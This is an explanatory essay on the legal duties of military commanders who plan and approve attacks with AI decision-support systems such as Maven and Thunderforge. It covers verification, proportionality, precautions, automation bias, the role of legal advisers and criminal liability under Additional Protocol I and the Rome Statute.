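# Commanders' duties when planning with AI: knowing the legal consequences and keeping control

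## How commanders plan with AI and which rules apply

Military planning turns a mission from a higher authority into orders that units can carry out. A commander, the officer with authority to approve a plan or an attack, directs the work, and a staff of other officers does most of it. Over the past decade, armed forces have brought artificial intelligence into planning, largely through decision-support systems, which give people information, predictions or recommendations but leave the decision to them. International humanitarian law, which limits how parties may fight an armed conflict and protects those not fighting, applies to decisions made with these systems just as it does to any others.

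Headquarters used computers long before they used AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, separate older tools, which follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input, from systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. An officer can check an older tool's output by hand, for example by calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, but has no comparable calculation to redo when a trained model labels a blur in drone footage as a vehicle. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, conclude from case studies and seven interviews that AI decision support is already deeply embedded in the tools commanders use to direct their forces.

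### Commander, staff and legal adviser

In the US Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), a manual on how headquarters run operations, the commander drives the process, and the staff helps the commander understand the situation, make decisions and put them into effect. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's current planning manual, the commander steps in formally at set points, giving guidance at the start and again after the staff has analysed the mission, choosing between options, and issuing a directive for turning the chosen option into a plan. The staff does most of the work between those points, and that is where most of the AI is used.

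A legal adviser is a military lawyer who advises a commander on the law governing an operation. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on planning and carrying out attacks, requires states to have such lawyers available. They do not approve operations. A commander can overrule them but is then responsible for the result.

Software has begun to appear in this role too. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves) on the department's general AI portal were providing "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" and replacing "static manuals". In September, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), he said the department was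 still exploring pilot programmes for legal advice, with humans remaining in the process. He was discussing contracts at the time and may have meant different tools. Neither statement placed an agent in the chain that approves an attack. Still, an agent generates a new answer each time, whereas government lawyers have settled the text of a manual and anyone can look it up afterwards.

### The systems on the public record

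The most widely used system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video, and its main builder is the software company Palantir. It combines many intelligence feeds on one map. Every US combatant command, the top level of headquarters for running operations, uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Stanley told Congress that it has more than 50,000 users. In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a formal programme with stable funding by the end of the fiscal year in September (DefenseScoop, 2026).

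Thunderforge is a newer system built for planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced in March 2025 that Scale AI would build a prototype with Anduril and Microsoft, first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) says the military wanted software that summarises large volumes of information, drafts plans and orders, tests courses of action in automated wargames and compares their advantages and risks. These tasks cover nearly the whole planning process, but a list of what the buyer wanted doesn't show that the product does them well.

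### From mission to orders

Armies name the planning steps slightly differently, but the seven in the US Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual the Army has since replaced, closely match NATO's current sequence.

Planning starts when the headquarters receives a mission. The staff collects what it knows and frames the problem, and the commander gives first guidance. At this stage, AI mostly helps them understand the situation. Computer-vision models label objects in satellite and drone imagery, and Stanley says commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now see them in minutes, with detected targets already marked. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the journalist Katrina Manson's count of 179 data sources behind Maven at US Central Command in 2024.

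In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, which forces are available, what is still unknown, and what limits apply, including legal ones. This work consists of reading and summarising, which language models do quickly. Scale AI's *Decision-Ready AI* advertises 36% faster mission analysis, but the figure comes from the company selling the product. If a summary leaves out a restriction, such as a hospital's location or a condition in the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), the omission is easy to miss, and every later step goes ahead without it.

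Next the staff develops courses of action, which are possible ways of carrying out the mission, in enough detail to compare them. The most concrete public example of AI doing this comes from a Palantir sales demonstration, which NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes, citing Wired. An analyst asks a chatbot how to respond to what may be an armoured battalion. The chatbot proposes an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, and the analyst can send these options to a commander for approval. The demonstration shows only what the company was offering. However, Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven, told Manson that language models can help analysts develop courses of action. Even a well-drafted course of action is useless if it depends on missiles that won't be available. Stanley said in September that the war with Iran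 had revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

Staff officers then test each course of action by playing the opponent's likely moves against it, turn by turn, and noting where it fails. Bob Stephenson, an official at US Indo-Pacific Command, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that the command was about to bring Thunderforge into its Pacific Sentry exercise and was already using a language model to assess courses of action. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds that the command tested some of the tools in a tabletop exercise that June and that the project was still at an early stage. It also reports that the design has several agents critique a war plan in parallel to flag weaknesses human planners had neglected. These accounts establish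 that a trial took place, but not that the agents find the weaknesses that matter.

The staff compares the remaining courses of action using criteria such as risk, speed and cost, and recommends one. The Thunderforge solicitation called for software to produce this comparison too. The choice of criteria and their weights strongly influences which course is recommended, and a program can use weights that neither the commander nor the staff chose.

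Commanders approve plans, and no official account of Maven or Thunderforge describes software doing so. Maven does change the conditions in which commanders decide. Stanley describes a single display shared by everyone from the deployed operator to the President. Working from the same information helps them discuss a plan when that information is right, but if it is wrong, they may have no other source to check it against.

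Finally the staff writes the orders, but NATO's commanders and staffs are to keep revising the plan as circumstances change. In a US Air Force experiment that DefenseScoop (2025) covered, participants tested tools for quick re-planning while the organisers added threats, bad weather, weapon shortages and closed air bases. The Pentagon's CDAO, the office that Stanley heads, is developing AI agents for a wider range of decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

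### Where target selection joins the plan

Targeting is a cycle that runs alongside these steps and draws on them. The plan's objectives determine what is worth attacking. Analysts and staff officers then identify, analyse, track and vet particular targets, and someone with the authority approves them. Staff list some targets during planning, long before an operation. They find others once it is under way, when the same work must be done in hours or minutes, which militaries call dynamic targeting.

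The official record on AI is most detailed for this stage. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the software has detected, reviews the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, compares them by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effect, all in one program. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. CSIS gives those criteria as examples, so there may be others, but it does not mention expected civilian harm. Stanley has also used the phrase "course of action" for this stage. Planners mean something much larger by it, but here it is roughly a choice of who shoots, made after a target has been found.

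Stanley testified that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran since February 2026. CSIS puts the number struck in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, or about one every 86 seconds. These counts do not show how many of the targets AI found, how many came from lists analysts drew up before the war, or how long anyone spent on each. Stanley also told the subcommittee that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds" and later that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not define either measure, and the difference matters because a commander has almost no time to think if targeting takes seconds rather than hours.

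The number of people involved has also fallen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Mande and Allen write that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but they offer no measurement of either.

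Much of the other available information comes from press reports. Journalists have reported that US forces used Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, through Maven in the war with Iran. The Pentagon has since declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and CSIS found it unclear which models would replace Claude, so officers may eventually use the same interface with a different model. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which help propose targets and identify suspected combatants in Gaza, are also known chiefly from press reports. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that outsiders without privileged access struggle to tell what technology such a system contains or what part it played in a particular use of force.

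### Advice and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who can refuse to act on it, and nothing happens until that person acts. This difference has also shaped diplomacy. Nadibaidze and colleagues observe that the long-running United Nations talks have concentrated on weapons and given less attention to advisory systems, which may matter more.

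Many smaller decisions come before the commander's formal one. By the time a target reaches the commander, a model has marked one vehicle and left another unmarked, and an algorithm has ranked one weapon first. In Palantir's demonstration, a chatbot has also narrowed the possible responses to three. A commander who picks artillery has chosen freely among those three, but may never have considered watching the enemy battalion for another day. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

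In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for commanders from a military centre for air power, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) write that AI's true power lies in supporting human decisions rather than replacing them. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that calling a system "support" presumes that it strengthens the human role, when in many instances it appears to weaken it. Their view is the better starting point for judging a particular decision, because only the facts of that decision can show whether the system supported the commander. States have competing formulas for how much of a decision must remain human.

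### The basic rules

Three rules govern every attack, whatever tools went into planning it.

Under the principle of distinction, commanders may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

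Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The harm and the advantage are both forecasts, and the advantage depends on the plan's aim, so work that software did several steps earlier can become part of the legal judgement.

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify a target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places several of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes staff officers as well as the commander who approves the attack.

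Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. They are still bound by customary law, which develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. In its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law, the International Committee of the Red Cross found that distinction, proportionality and precautions bind all states, in both civil and interstate wars. The US government objected to the study's method and does not accept every phrase of the Protocol as custom, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires all three. These rules therefore apply to American strikes on Iran, even though neither state has joined the Protocol.

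The rules on legal review are less settled. Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to examine whether they can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers dispute whether customary law requires the same of other states, though the United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons under its own policy. One pressing legal question, according to Trabucco and Larsen, is whether Article 36 applies to decision-support systems at all.

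## What a commander must judge before approving an attack

An officer has to decide on each attack, whether or not the state reviews its decision-support software as it would a weapon, and most of the law applies to that decision. Additional Protocol I, drafted in the 1970s, sets out the duties in a handful of articles. A commander using AI has the same duties as one working from paper maps, but has to carry them out using facts that software has already sorted, merged or ranked.

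### The duties in the treaty text

Article 57, on precautions, begins by requiring armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Operations include more than attacks, which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Moving a brigade through a town is an operation even if nobody fires, so the duty applies while staff officers are drafting courses of action, before anyone has named a target.

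Verifying a target includes checking that it does not have special protection, as a hospital does. Those who plan or decide on an attack must try to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it, when they choose weapons and tactics. If several objectives would bring a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

Software built for speed does not necessarily help with these comparisons. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, Maven ranked weapons by time, distance and fuel, which identifies a quick or convenient weapon. To choose the weapon that would harm the fewest civilians, a commander needs a comparison of the civilian harm expected from each, and the staff must produce it if the program does not.

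Under the treaty, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends beyond the people who plan or decide on it. The attack must stop once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive, and a pilot or watch officer may be the one who notices. After the commander approves an attack, someone must therefore keep checking for facts that would reverse the decision, and must have a way to reach the people about to strike.

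The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) sets no number or ratio for what counts as excessive. The same paragraph forbids bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as though they were one. That ban was a response to area bombing, but it matters again when software groups nearby detections into a single marked zone, because staff planning against the zone may overlook a street of houses between the detections.

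Article 50 of the Protocol treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52 requires attackers who are unsure whether the enemy is using a house, school or place of worship for military action to presume that it is not. Some states accept these presumptions only within limits. Britain declared on joining the Protocol that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The Pentagon had earlier denied that customary law contains such a presumption, but its *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. None of these texts specifies a confidence score that would be enough to remove doubt.

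Article 83(2) also requires any authority responsible for applying the Protocol in wartime to be "fully acquainted with the text thereof", so a commander cannot leave all knowledge of the rules to the lawyer. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by people under their command, suppress and report any that occur, and ensure that subordinates know their obligations. An operator who thinks a high confidence score counts as verification does not know those obligations, so the commander has to correct the mistake. Commanders can also be criminally liable for failures of supervision, under separate conditions.

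For states outside the Protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the customary counterparts of the Article 57 duties in its online casebook. The two sets of duties may not match exactly. At a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), an Israeli military speaker, speaking in a personal capacity, noted disagreement about the scope and phrasing of the customary duties. An American or Israeli commander can rely on the outline above but should get the national wording from a legal adviser.

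### What "feasible" means

Some duties do not depend on what is feasible. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an online guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, warns that the standard varies from one precaution to another, and the treaty text supports this.

| Duty under Article 57 | Limit in the text |
|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | None |
| Verify the target | Everything feasible |
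| Choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm | All feasible precautions |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | None |
| Cancel or suspend an attack | Once the problem becomes apparent |
| Warn civilians | Unless circumstances do not permit |
| Prefer the less dangerous of similar objectives | When a choice is possible |

So a shortage of time can excuse a thinner check of the target, but never an attack that the commander expects to be disproportionate.

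The Protocol does not define "feasible", but several states did so in declarations when they joined. Britain's declaration defines it as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Later treaties on particular weapons, some of which the United States has joined, use almost the same words. The standard therefore varies with the situation. A headquarters preparing next week's strikes can do far more checking than a patrol under fire.

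States have also qualified which information counts. Britain's declaration refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to commanders at the relevant time, while Austria's treats the information actually available as decisive. The difference would matter if drone footage of children entering a building was stored in the headquarters' system but ranked so low that nobody opened it. That footage was reasonably available, since any officer could have opened it, but whether it was actually available is open to argument. The British wording fits better with a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because opening a file is feasible. If there are a million files, however, the staff can't open them all, and the sensible question is whether they had set up the system so that signs of civilians would surface.

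Trabucco and Larsen, drawing on press reports, say that Israel's Gospel system can produce 200 targets in ten days, a number that would take 25 to 30 analysts about 200 days. The treaty does not settle whether a headquarters that receives targets at this rate can claim that an hour's check on each is not feasible. The claim is weak for fixed sites such as bunkers and depots, because most of them will still be there tomorrow and identifying them faster does not make striking them more urgent. It is stronger for a rocket launcher that will drive away within minutes.

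### The reasonable commander

Courts accept that commanders will sometimes be wrong. They usually judge whether an attack was proportionate by the test in *Prosecutor v Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted the general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. Under that test, an attack is disproportionate if someone reasonably well informed, placed in the attacker's actual situation and using the information at hand sensibly, could have expected it to cause excessive civilian casualties.

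Each part of the test bears on planning with AI. The test imagines a reasonably well-informed person, so a commander cannot plead ignorance of something a competent officer would have found out. That person is placed in the commander's actual circumstances, with the same deadline and sources. The commander must also make reasonable use of the available information, and passing along a recommendation unread hardly counts as using it. The test concerns what someone could have expected before the attack, whatever the outcome.

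A commander who aims only to avoid conviction can still break the rule for planning attacks, because criminal courts treat doubt more leniently. Article 50 requires a planner who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. According to the ICTY's summary of the case, prosecutors who charge someone with attacking people of doubtful status must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant.

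A Second World War case shows how judges treat a decision based on a false picture of the situation. In late 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway and had his troops destroy houses and transport links so that a pursuing Soviet army could not use them. The pursuit he feared did not come. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that hindsight might show the destruction to have been unnecessary. It convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one because he could honestly have concluded at the time that military necessity required the destruction. The tribunal protected a mistaken judgement, but Rendulic had reached it after considering the relevant factors and possibilities.

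Rendulic had misread the enemy himself, whereas today a program may mislead the commander. The principle can still protect a commander who examined a report that looked sound, but it gives much less protection to one who never asked where the report came from. Trabucco and Larsen add that if a system keeps producing errors, the commander must disregard its output, and must stop using it as soon as reasonable doubt about its reliability becomes apparent, even if higher authorities have ordered its use. This is hard for an officer under such orders. In practice, the commander might leave the system running, report the fault and refuse to base any attack on its output.

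The standard of what a reasonable commander would do has a weakness, because what seems reasonable to commanders depends partly on their training and on what their colleagues do. If every headquarters begins approving computer-generated targets after a glance, that may start to look reasonable. The text of Article 57 offers some protection against this because it requires "everything feasible", and a check can still be feasible after officers have stopped doing it.

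### Four questions a commander must be able to answer

No treaty contains a checklist for decisions made with AI, but the duties above come down to four questions:

1. Which rule governs this decision?
2. Which facts does it turn on?
3. What did the system do to those facts?
4. What remains uncertain?

Suppose a program marks a three-storey building in a town as an enemy command post, based on radio signals and vehicles stopping outside. It estimates that a night strike would kill four civilians and recommends a bomb.

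The commander has to answer three separate questions: whether the building is a military objective (verification), whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would spare some of the four people (precautions), and whether the remaining deaths would be excessive (proportionality). Proportionality is best judged last, because nobody knows what harm remains until the staff has looked for ways to avoid it. Commanders who go straight to the casualty figure may overlook that a proportionate attack can still break Article 57 if a feasible alternative would have killed fewer civilians.

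Only a few of the facts on the screen determine whether a commander should approve an attack on an enemy command post. The building must be in military use now, because the treaty defines a military objective by the circumstances at the time. If the staff moved out on Tuesday, the building is no longer a military objective. The commander must also consider how many people are in the basement and how much destroying the command post would help the commander's own plan this week.

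The third question is what sensors recorded and what software inferred. Sensors picked up radio signals and vehicles, from which the program inferred a command post. It may have combined signals from Monday with traffic from Thursday, and discarded reports that fell below some threshold. The casualty figure may come from a census taken before half the town fled, or before refugees filled it. Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, warn that one error can cascade when several systems feed a single decision. If the casualty program treats people inside a command post as soldiers, wrongly labeling a site as a command post both exaggerates the military advantage and lowers the estimate of civilian deaths.

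Commanders can easily underestimate uncertainty when a system has a high accuracy figure. For example, a hypothetical program for identifying fighters might correctly classify 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians. In a district with 200 fighters among 10,000 adults, it would flag 180 of the fighters and 980 of the 9,800 civilians, so fewer than one in six of the people it flagged would be fighters. A commander would be making a grave mistake to take "90% accurate" to mean that a flagged person is 90% likely to be a fighter.

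If feasible checks leave the commander in doubt about whether a house is in military use, the presumption in Article 52 applies and the attack cannot go ahead. Doubt about whether three or five civilians are nearby does not rule out the attack by itself, but the commander must weigh it. Stating in advance what would change the decision, such as a family arriving or the vehicles leaving, helps whoever is watching know when to call off the strike.

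### How well must a commander understand the system?

Article 57 requires commanders to verify targets and does not mention the instruments they use. On a narrow reading, a commander need only verify the target itself and can leave the software to engineers. This reading has considerable merit, because commanders have long relied on radar and intercepted signals they could not have explained, and on informants they had never met. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol accepts that people who decide on attacks will act on information from others and cannot know every target personally. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it, so a machine that did it equally well would satisfy the rule.

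However, the same commentary holds that decision-makers with even a slight doubt must ask for more information. A commander who does not know when a program tends to be wrong will not know when to doubt it. Commanders also need some idea of how reliable information is to make reasonable use of it, as the Galić judges required. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Greipl writes that existing law assumes people stay sufficiently aware of, or in control of, what their technology produces. Trabucco and Larsen point out that when a model's workings are opaque, nobody can trace how it reached a recommendation or confirm that it worked as intended. They recommend telling Danish commanders about a system's training, testing and risks.

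NATO intelligence staffs grade a human source's reliability with a letter and a report's credibility with a number, so a commander can tell how much weight a report deserves without meeting the informant. Commanders need a similar assessment of an AI model. They should know what it was built to detect, how often it missed things or raised false alarms in tests, whether the test conditions resembled the present terrain, sensors and enemy, and how it has performed recently in the same campaign. This requires no mathematics, and a specialist on the staff can keep track of the details, but someone must have tested the model.

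How much the commander needs to know about the program also depends on how much the decision relies on its output. The program's error rate hardly matters if a drone crew has watched the building for a day and seen officers coming and going, but if the program's label is the only evidence, the decision depends almost entirely on that rate.

Greipl doubts that awareness of this kind is enough. Her example is software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave. It may flag a disabled civilian as a threat if the training data did not cover the way that person moves, and officers are unlikely to notice the error when the output matches what they already believe. Test results would reveal this only if the tests had included such people. She concludes that safeguards such as time for critical review may reduce the risk but are unlikely to be sufficient.

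Her objection is a reason to ask who and what the testing left out, but it does not justify the narrow reading. The duty to verify should include knowing how far to trust an output for the purpose at hand, though not how the model computed it. If nobody on the staff knows how far to trust it, the output is only a lead, and the staff has to verify the target by other means.

### Can numbers settle proportionality?

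Militaries estimated civilian casualties by formula before they had AI. In collateral damage estimation, staff officers combine a weapon's effects with the type of building and the number of people likely to be near it. US forces also used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a higher level. The Pentagon had dropped this value from its doctrine by 2018. AI can now supply more of the inputs for casualty estimates, and do so faster.

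Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that such tools may reduce proportionality to a computation and displace the judgement it requires. One of her examples is the cut-off value, which was a threshold for approval, not a legal limit. A commander with authority to approve up to ten deaths may come to regard nine as acceptable, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The commander may also neglect the earlier duty to look for alternatives, even though nine avoidable deaths are unlawful however high the threshold.

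Legal scholars object more fundamentally to software that would advise whether an attack is proportionate, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit and so no calculation can show that one outweighs the other. A trained model would have to learn how to weigh them from past attacks that someone had labelled proportionate or excessive, and it would then apply that person's judgement to circumstances the person never saw. Zhou and Greipl likewise hold that the evaluations the law requires are too complex and dependent on context to be reduced to formulas or numbers. In their view, a system's output can inform a legal judgement but must not replace it.

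The argument for numerical estimates starts from the treaty, which requires commanders to act on what they expect. An expectation without a number is just a vaguer forecast. "A few casualties" may mean two to one officer and twenty to another. Numbers let a staff compare two bombs or two times of day, as the duty to reduce harm requires. They also let analysts check forecasts against results and correct the method if, for example, estimates for apartment blocks are too low month after month. Analysts can't do this with a hunch the commander never stated.

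The critics accept much of this. Zhou and Greipl say that AI performs well at well-defined tasks such as choosing a weapon, and that militaries may consider its estimates of collateral damage. Dorsey acknowledges that such tools can in some cases help prevent violations. The disagreement is about the last step, from an estimate of harm to a verdict on whether that harm is excessive, and there the critics are right. Four expected deaths might be excessive in an attack on a lone lookout but not in an attack on a headquarters directing fire onto a crowded town. The military advantage, which depends on the plan, differs between the two attacks, and so does the value a responsible person puts on it.

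Estimates of harm also need care because they contain legal choices. A person or program has decided, for example, who counts as a civilian. Many estimates leave out secondary explosions and slower effects, such as the loss of water after a strike on a power line. The same figure can also describe very different risks. "Four expected deaths" might mean that about four people are in the building, or that there is a 90% chance it is empty and a 10% chance that forty people are sheltering there, which also averages four. The obvious precaution in the second case is to look again before striking, but a commander who sees only the average has no reason to order it.

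Commanders can rely partly, but not solely, on numerical estimates to judge proportionality, provided they know the estimates' range and what the estimates leave out. When a program reports an attack as "proportionate", the commander must still work out whether it is.

### When the law may require an AI tool

A commander who leaves a useful tool unused may also breach the duty to do everything feasible. If available software could search recent footage for signs of civilians in two minutes, and the staff has two minutes, running it looks like a feasible precaution. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor gives this view some support. It wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets, but have some discretion over which means to use. Dorsey also cites an article by H. W. Meerveld and colleagues,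 *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*, whose title puts the case in moral terms.

The argument holds only if the tool is available to this commander at this time, has been tested for the task, and adds something that the staff's other sources lack. Article 57 does not oblige anyone to fight with equipment they do not have, and an unreliable check can do more harm than none. Lawyers have had the same debate about precision-guided weapons and commonly take a similar view. They see no general duty to own or always use such weapons, but possibly a duty to use one in a particular attack when it is at hand and would spare civilians.

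Not every AI tool counts as a precaution. A tool that mainly finds more targets does not by itself protect civilians. Zhou and Greipl suggest uses that would help, such as gathering open-source information on where civilians are, recognising protective emblems and mapping how infrastructure is connected, so that planners can foresee the wider effects of a strike. They also observe that systems developed specifically to protect civilians are largely missing. For now, the argument therefore applies more in principle than in practice at most headquarters. Where such a tool does exist, a commander should re-examine the target if it reports civilians, but should not treat a report of none as proof that the building is empty.

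### What a legal adviser can and cannot take on

Article 82 requires advisers to be available "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level". Their job is to advise on how the Protocol applies and how to teach it to the troops. *Organization for Battle*, an article on the military lawyer's role under Article 82, records that the drafters expected the provision to promote observance of the law.

A good legal adviser can take a lot of work off a commander. The lawyer can say which rule governs, how the state has qualified it, and whether the target might have special protection. They can also say whether the facts, as the staff presents them, would support an attack, and which missing fact would change the answer. When AI is part of the process, the lawyer may help most by asking how the system arrived at a fact until somebody explains it.

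The legal adviser cannot supply the facts about a target. In the Israeli procedure that Trabucco and Larsen describe from press reports, a lawyer examines Gospel's recommendations with intelligence, operations, engineering and munitions officers, and so can question the people who understand the data. But they all receive the same target package, so if the software is wrong about the building, the legal opinion will rest on a false premise even though its legal reasoning is sound.

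A legal adviser cannot decide how much a target matters to the plan, or whether the expected deaths would be excessive. Those judgements draw on military experience and the commander's own aims. Consulting the adviser is evidence that the commander acted reasonably, but it does not transfer the decision to the adviser or make an unlawful attack lawful. Ignoring the advice without a good reason is evidence that the commander acted unreasonably.

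A legal adviser who used to examine five targets a day cannot give fifty the same attention, and at some point is available in name only. The commander can ask for more lawyers or approve fewer attacks. An AI agent that answers questions about the law of armed conflict would not solve the problem, because Article 82 was written with human advisers in mind and the agent would work from the same target package as everyone else. If the lawyer asks how the program identified a building and nobody in the room knows, the commander has to decide whether the attack can wait for an answer.

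## When a commander is liable for an AI-assisted decision

If the commander does not wait, and the building turns out to be full of families, the strike may be a war crime, a disciplinary matter, a breach by the state, or none of these. The rules on precautions cover far more conduct than criminal law, so a careless check can violate Article 57 but lead only to a reprimand. Much depends on what the commander believed, which a convincing recommendation from a program can change.

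### Ordering an unlawful attack

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes people liable for crimes they commit themselves, commit through someone else, or order (Article 25, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*). A commander who approves a criminal strike cannot shift the blame to the pilot or the software. Article 33 allows a defence of superior orders in narrow conditions, but the order must come from a government or a superior, so an AI system's recommendation does not qualify.

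Under Article 8 of the Statute, the International Criminal Court can try someone in a war between states for intentionally directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects, or for launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". The Protocol's proportionality rule is wider because it also forbids harm that is excessive but not clearly so, and because it depends on what the attacker expected, which is easier to show than what the attacker knew. For civil wars, the crimes listed in Article 8 include attacks on civilians and hospitals but not disproportionate attacks.

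Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, appeal judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga read those words as requiring virtual certainty. That reading excludes recklessness (knowingly taking a serious risk without justification) and negligence (missing a risk that a careful person would have seen). For attacks on civilians in a civil war, the accused must also have intended civilians to be the object of the attack, according to the International Criminal Court's *Article 8 (2) (e)*, an extract from the list of elements that judges use. The elements for wars between states include the same requirement.

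The introduction to those elements, in the International Criminal Court's *Elementi del crimine* (2000), lets judges infer intent and knowledge from the circumstances, so prosecutors do not need a confession. As a rule, the accused need not have personally made a value judgement, such as whether treatment was inhumane. A footnote makes an exception for disproportionate attacks, where the accused must have judged the harm clearly excessive. A commander who accepts a program's assessment that an attack is proportionate without thinking has failed in a basic duty, yet the prosecutor then has no such judgement to prove.

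Other courts have accepted a lower standard. The judges who convicted General Galić held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence was not. National courts may follow either approach, so a commander's liability depends partly on where the trial takes place.

A mistake of fact excuses the accused under Article 32 only if it negates the mental element of the crime. A commander who honestly mistakes a boarding house for a headquarters does not intend to attack civilians, so a charge of intentionally attacking them fails at the ICC even if the belief was foolish. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, describes a stricter test, under which a mistake excuses only if a reasonable commander could have made it in good faith after taking all feasible precautions. Article 32 contains no such condition. The stricter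 test fits offences of negligence, where the prosecutor tries to prove that the mistake was unreasonable.

Few cases would reach the International Criminal Court. It can normally act only if the accused's state, or the state where the conduct took place, has joined the court or accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court ordinarily couldn't hear a case about American strikes on Iran unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the situation. A single mistaken strike is also an unlikely case because Article 8 of the court's statute directs it particularly towards crimes that are part of a plan or happen on a large scale.

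### Failing to control subordinates

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The superior must have had effective control over the offenders and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures. The treaties differ on what the superior must have known. The older wording is in *Article 86* of Additional Protocol I (ICRC, 1977), while Article 28 of the Rome Statute has separate rules for military commanders and civilian superiors.

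| Standard | Where it applies | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew" | Both treaties | The superior was aware of the crimes |
| "Had information which should have enabled them to conclude" | Protocol, Article 86(2) | Information pointing to the crimes was available to the superior |
| "Should have known" | Rome Statute, military commanders | A commander doing the job properly would have found out |
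| "Consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" | Rome Statute, civilian superiors | The superior chose to ignore clear information |

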